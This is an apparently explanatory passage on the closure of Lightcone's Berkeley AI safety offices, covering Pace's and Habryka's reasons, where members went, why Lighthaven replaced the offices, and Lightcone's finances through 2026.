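Habryka grew more distant from EA and, probably in early 2025, announced that he was leaving the EA Forum because his comments there had little point and did at least a bit of harm. He wrote that a closed group of leaders with few intellectual achievements now shaped the community, and that he no longer saw how arguments on the forum could change what the community did. He was sure that everyone involved had made a difference, but not whether it was good or bad ("just unclear what sign"). A CEA employee who worked on the forum disagreed, and knew of at least two people with some power outside EA who had acted on something they read there.

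He returned to the question in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (April 2026). He wrote that he sometimes considered quitting, and that this baffled his friends, who compared the AI safety movement with a world in which nobody worked on the problem. He thought the realistic alternative was a patchwork of small, muddled groups that would achieve less but would not all fail together and would be a less attractive target for bad actors. This fills a gap in the earlier argument by explaining how the ecosystem could do some good and still be worse than what would have developed without it.

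One reader objected that divided groups are usually easier to take over, citing the Spanish conquerors who exploited rivalries in the Americas. Habryka answered that a loose movement led by whoever has the most prestige gathers money and talent but has no formal membership or courts to protect them. He estimated that more than half of the talent in AI safety worked at the leading AI companies, and he thought the companies' incentives strongly affected what the whole field believed about how hard alignment is. In the comments on *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, he wrote that he would be surprised if his own site, LessWrong, still had roughly the culture he wanted in ten years.

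A day later he argued the other side in *Democracy is worth it* (2026), saying that good people should not abandon a flawed project just to keep their hands clean, and that institutions can repair great mistakes as they go. His main example was the colonisation of North America, which he thought worthwhile despite its atrocities. Many readers objected strongly, and one pointed out that someone might write just this kind of essay to defend working at Anthropic. Habryka recommended that the trustees who help oversee Anthropic do the job full time and have the power to act if they see something wrong. He explained in a comment that he wrote the essay because people around him were doing some clearly good things and some really bad ones, including work on AI capabilities, and he still had not decided whether to stay and fix the project or leave and build something new.

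## Was the office itself working, and what replaced it?

Pace also had practical complaints about the office, which he set out in January 2023 in one of the messages that became *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Most would have applied even if the community had been doing only good.

### Pace's case against offices

One complaint was about running two sites, since Lightcone now also owned the Rose Garden Inn. Pace thought he had to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to notice how its culture was changing and what problems people had. Doing that at two sites would mean a lot of travel and make it harder for the team to concentrate. This was a good reason to leave WeWork but not to stop running an office, because moving the office into the inn would have solved the problem.

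He also found it hard to experiment with an office. He might have wanted to help members start projects, learn useful concepts or hold arguments to a higher standard. But he thought that someone who runs an office has mostly promised to provide a basic resource and then leave people alone. Changing an office also disrupts people who have arranged their working lives around it, whereas a workshop that goes badly is over in a few days.

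Another problem, for Pace, was that Lightcone had hosted many SERI MATS participants for months but had barely got to know them. He would have preferred to start with a four-day workshop, like the ones on AI risk that other groups in the community had run for computer scientists. The team could have spent those days thinking with the participants and then invested further in a few of the best. That would have cost less per person, but Lightcone would have had to pick out promising researchers after four days, which is much harder than providing desks.

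Pace was also disappointed by how little members invested in one another. He felt that they had no great aspirations for themselves or their colleagues, and didn't believe that the person at the next desk might change the course of history. He partly blamed the format, since an office leaves out much of people's lives, including most of their socialising, but he wasn't really sure of the cause. He looked for signs of investment such as songs, stories or in-jokes about the place, but soon after it opened he sensed that nobody was going to put that much of themselves into it. He named three exceptions: Alex Mennen's maths talks, John Wentworth's Framing Practica, and some of the ways the shard theory teams worked together.

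Finally, Pace thought that few new projects had come out of collaborations at the office, except between people who already had a long history. This is probably his most damaging complaint, because the team had built the office partly to help researchers find collaborators. But he did not count the projects, and a year and a half is not long for strangers to meet, learn to trust each other and start a project.

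### Evidence that the office helped

Some members thought the office had helped them a great deal. One commenter, who had been there in the summer during SERI MATS, wrote that being able to talk to lots of alignment researchers had made them learn more than three times as fast as in a place where nobody else worked on alignment. Habryka had wanted to end that kind of isolation. But the commenter was also on a training programme at the time, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the office.

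Pace did not say which good effects he had learned about when he interviewed members that January. The members were about to lose a free office, which gave them a reason to emphasize its benefits, although he felt the conversations were honest.

Open Philanthropy gathered broader evidence in a 2023 survey, which Habryka quotes in Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025). About 350 people replied, many of whom Open Philanthropy thought were doing some of the most promising work on global catastrophic risks. Each picked the four things from a long list that had mattered most to them. About 15 picked Lightcone's work other than LessWrong, compared with 40 for LessWrong (not counting Yudkowsky's writing) and 125 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The 15 must cover Lightcone's events and other projects as well as the offices, which had been open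 for less than two years. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, warned that the survey was bad at detecting harm, because people who had gained from these projects were more likely to be among the respondents.

Someone who had worked at the office since shortly after it opened thought it had gone less well than it could have. They advised a person who might set up another alignment research space to choose people who want to understand agents (systems that pursue goals) over people who want to reduce existential risk. This might have kept out some of the careerists Pace complained about, since few people study agents for the pay. Another commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that it would be quite bad to lock in one approach to AI safety research. That objection is strongest for a large shared hub like the Lightcone Offices. A small office can reasonably back one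 approach if researchers with other ideas have somewhere else to go.

Both sides relied mostly on personal impressions. Nobody compared the members with similar researchers who worked elsewhere, and Lightcone published a count of keycard visits but not of papers, projects or careers. Pace and the SERI MATS participant could both be right, because an office can help newcomers learn quickly without producing many new partnerships.

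### Where the members went

Habryka dropped the plan to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn in favour of what Pace called "a clean break", and members had eight weeks to find somewhere else. Pace had checked with people beforehand and believed this was long enough to avoid disrupting any SERI MATS mentorships and to let the resident organisations make new plans. He also set up a Slack channel for members to discuss what to do next.

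One commenter understood that the organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. The commenter asked what the closure was meant to change if their work would carry on much as before. If the commenter was right, the closure did little to slow the ecosystem that Habryka was worried about. It mainly freed Lightcone's staff to do something else, which was closer to Pace's reason for leaving than to Habryka's.

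FAR, one of the three resident organisations, opened FAR Labs, a coworking space in downtown Berkeley, in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, published that October, gives the opening date and says the space had about 30 members, mostly from four anchor organisations. *What's New at FAR.AI* puts the number at about 40 in December. The October announcement does not mention Lightcone or say who paid to set up the space.

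FAR Labs was also much smaller than the Lightcone Offices, which had given more than 100 people roughly permanent access. Most of them must have gone elsewhere, even if every early member of FAR Labs came from Lightcone. The financial model was different too, as FAR AI ran FAR Labs at cost or a slight loss and wanted members to cover the full cost eventually.

Members had other places to go. Constellation was still open in Berkeley in 2025 and ran a programme for visiting fellows, and FAR Labs took short-term visitors and long-term members. Mox offers similar space in San Francisco. *Lighthaven DC* (2026), a feasibility study for an events venue in Washington, describes Mox as dependent on grants or donors and suggests that Constellation is too. The study attributes much of this to turnover. People leave a coworking space when they join a bigger organisation, when their project fails, or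 when it succeeds and outgrows the space. A coworking space therefore needs a steady supply of new members, and bringing them in quickly can damage its culture.

### Why the same team opened Lighthaven

Later in 2023, Lightcone finished renovating the Rose Garden Inn and opened it for bookings as Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings. One reader later asked why Lighthaven was a priority for Lightcone in early 2025 if the offices might have been harmful, since it looked to the reader like a more polished version of the same thing.

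Habryka answered that Lighthaven mostly charges for what it provides, which makes the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". He had concluded from both projects that he should charge whenever possible, even if that prevented some worthwhile arrangements. Lighthaven also mostly hosts programmes and events. It had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, and Habryka felt good about supporting all of them. He would have felt conflicted about doing as much for everyone who had used the offices, and thought it would probably do harm. He added that Lighthaven was more selective, and that it was less insular because its big events brought in people from neighbouring communities.

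Pace had already described something similar in a January 2023 message. He wanted "an ongoing festival with lots of events and workshops and retreats", perhaps with a small office for independent alignment researchers. In the later exchange, a commenter who was evidently Pace quoted this passage as a close description of what had changed. He added that the team had never stopped believing in physical spaces, but had come to regret the ecosystem it first built one for.

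Lighthaven deals with most of Pace's practical complaints. The team has one site, and it can change an event the next time it runs or drop it. In 2025 more than 600 people came to LessOnline, its annual festival for bloggers and their readers. That November, 41 writers came to Inkhaven, a residency where they had to publish a blog post every day. Many of them wrote about the experience, which comes close to Pace's test of whether people make art about a place, although they also needed topics for their daily posts.

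Habryka's original worry was that Lightcone was helping the whole ecosystem more or less indiscriminately, and charging customers is a less convincing answer to that. It makes people less dependent on Lightcone's favour, but it doesn't show whether their work is good for the world. Customers may also be paying with money from the same few funders. When the campus opened, one of its staff wrote that they were happy to trade with anyone regardless of worldview, and that shared views mostly affected who got a discount. Mikhail Samin, who advises people not to donate to Lightcone, later complained that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman spoke. Altman heads OpenAI, one of the companies Habryka had said he would rather did not exist.

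The same problem comes up in Habryka's argument that Lighthaven is worth its cost. In 2024, Lightcone asked many organisers it already knew for the most they would pay, and charged them halfway between that figure and the extra cost of hosting the event. If an event cost $10,000 to host and was worth $20,000 to the organiser, the price was $15,000. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the hosting cost, so the total value was about 1.33 times what they paid. Lightcone applied this ratio to all of the venue's expected 2025 event revenue, about $3.1 million, and got a value of about $4.1 million, more than Lighthaven cost to run. Habryka concluded that Lighthaven was worth funding if the organisations that met there were worth funding, which is the kind of assumption he had stopped trusting when he closed the offices.

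MATS, as SERI MATS is now called, was also Lighthaven's largest customer. It booked the campus for five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue. Lightcone was still housing the programme Pace had cited as his example of investing too much in people too soon, although MATS now paid for the space.

The small group of residents addresses the worry much better, because Lightcone now chooses whom it supports for the long term. Still, Habryka's aims have moved back towards the old ones. In the 2025 appeal he wrote that Lightcone tries to take responsibility for the "end-to-end effectiveness" of the rationality, AI safety and existential risk communities, and to fix whatever is missing. He thought its influence on how the world is dealing with AI was "probably for the better", but admitted that this is exceptionally hard to know.

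### Lightcone's money since the closure

Lightcone also had a financial reason to charge. In June 2023, Habryka was looking for $3 million to $6 million for the next 12 months. He expected interest and upkeep on the Rose Garden Inn to cost about $1.7 million, and FTX's creditors might ask for up to $4 million. If donations fell well short, he planned to rent out the hotel more, and in the worst case Lightcone would default on its loan and sell the property. He had given up on moving the old office, but his budget still included an office space at the hotel.

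Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants in 2023, worth $2.96 million over two years. Most of the money was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. The foundation gave no reason for the exit, and it may have been unrelated to closing the offices.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later stopped supporting LessWrong too. Rose wrote in late 2024 that his team had not yet decided whether to keep funding Lightcone when Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to leave this broad area. Habryka believes that Open Philanthropy has "some kind of blacklist" that covers Lightcone. He has also said that Open Philanthropy's staff still consider Lightcone highly cost-effective.

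Lightcone turned to individual donors. By late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend around $3 million over the next 12 months, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The fundraiser brought in just over $2 million. Lightcone had already put off a $1 million interest payment on the campus, and could make it only after the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave more money in mid-2025.

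A year later, Lightcone had less than a month's spending in the bank. Habryka asked for $2 million to keep going as before and warned that with less than $1.4 million he would probably shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. The main donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 raised, not counting gifts made in other ways. *Lighthaven DC* describes both fundraisers as successful.

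In 2025, Lighthaven needed much less money from donors than the offices had. It cost about $3.6 million to run that year, including $1 million in interest, and earned about $3.2 million, so donors covered about $400,000. They had paid the whole cost of the offices, which was at least $1.4 million a year. About $300,000 of Lighthaven's costs was property tax that Lightcone hoped to get back. This comparison leaves out Lighthaven's renovations, which cost $7 million to $8 million.

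MATS has since arranged to move to its own space. Habryka thought this would raise Lighthaven's income in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other programme, but he did not expect to fill the gap completely in 2026. *Lighthaven DC* projects $3.5 million in revenue for the year, which should be enough to cover the campus's interest payments for the first time, but adds that autumn bookings were still sparse.
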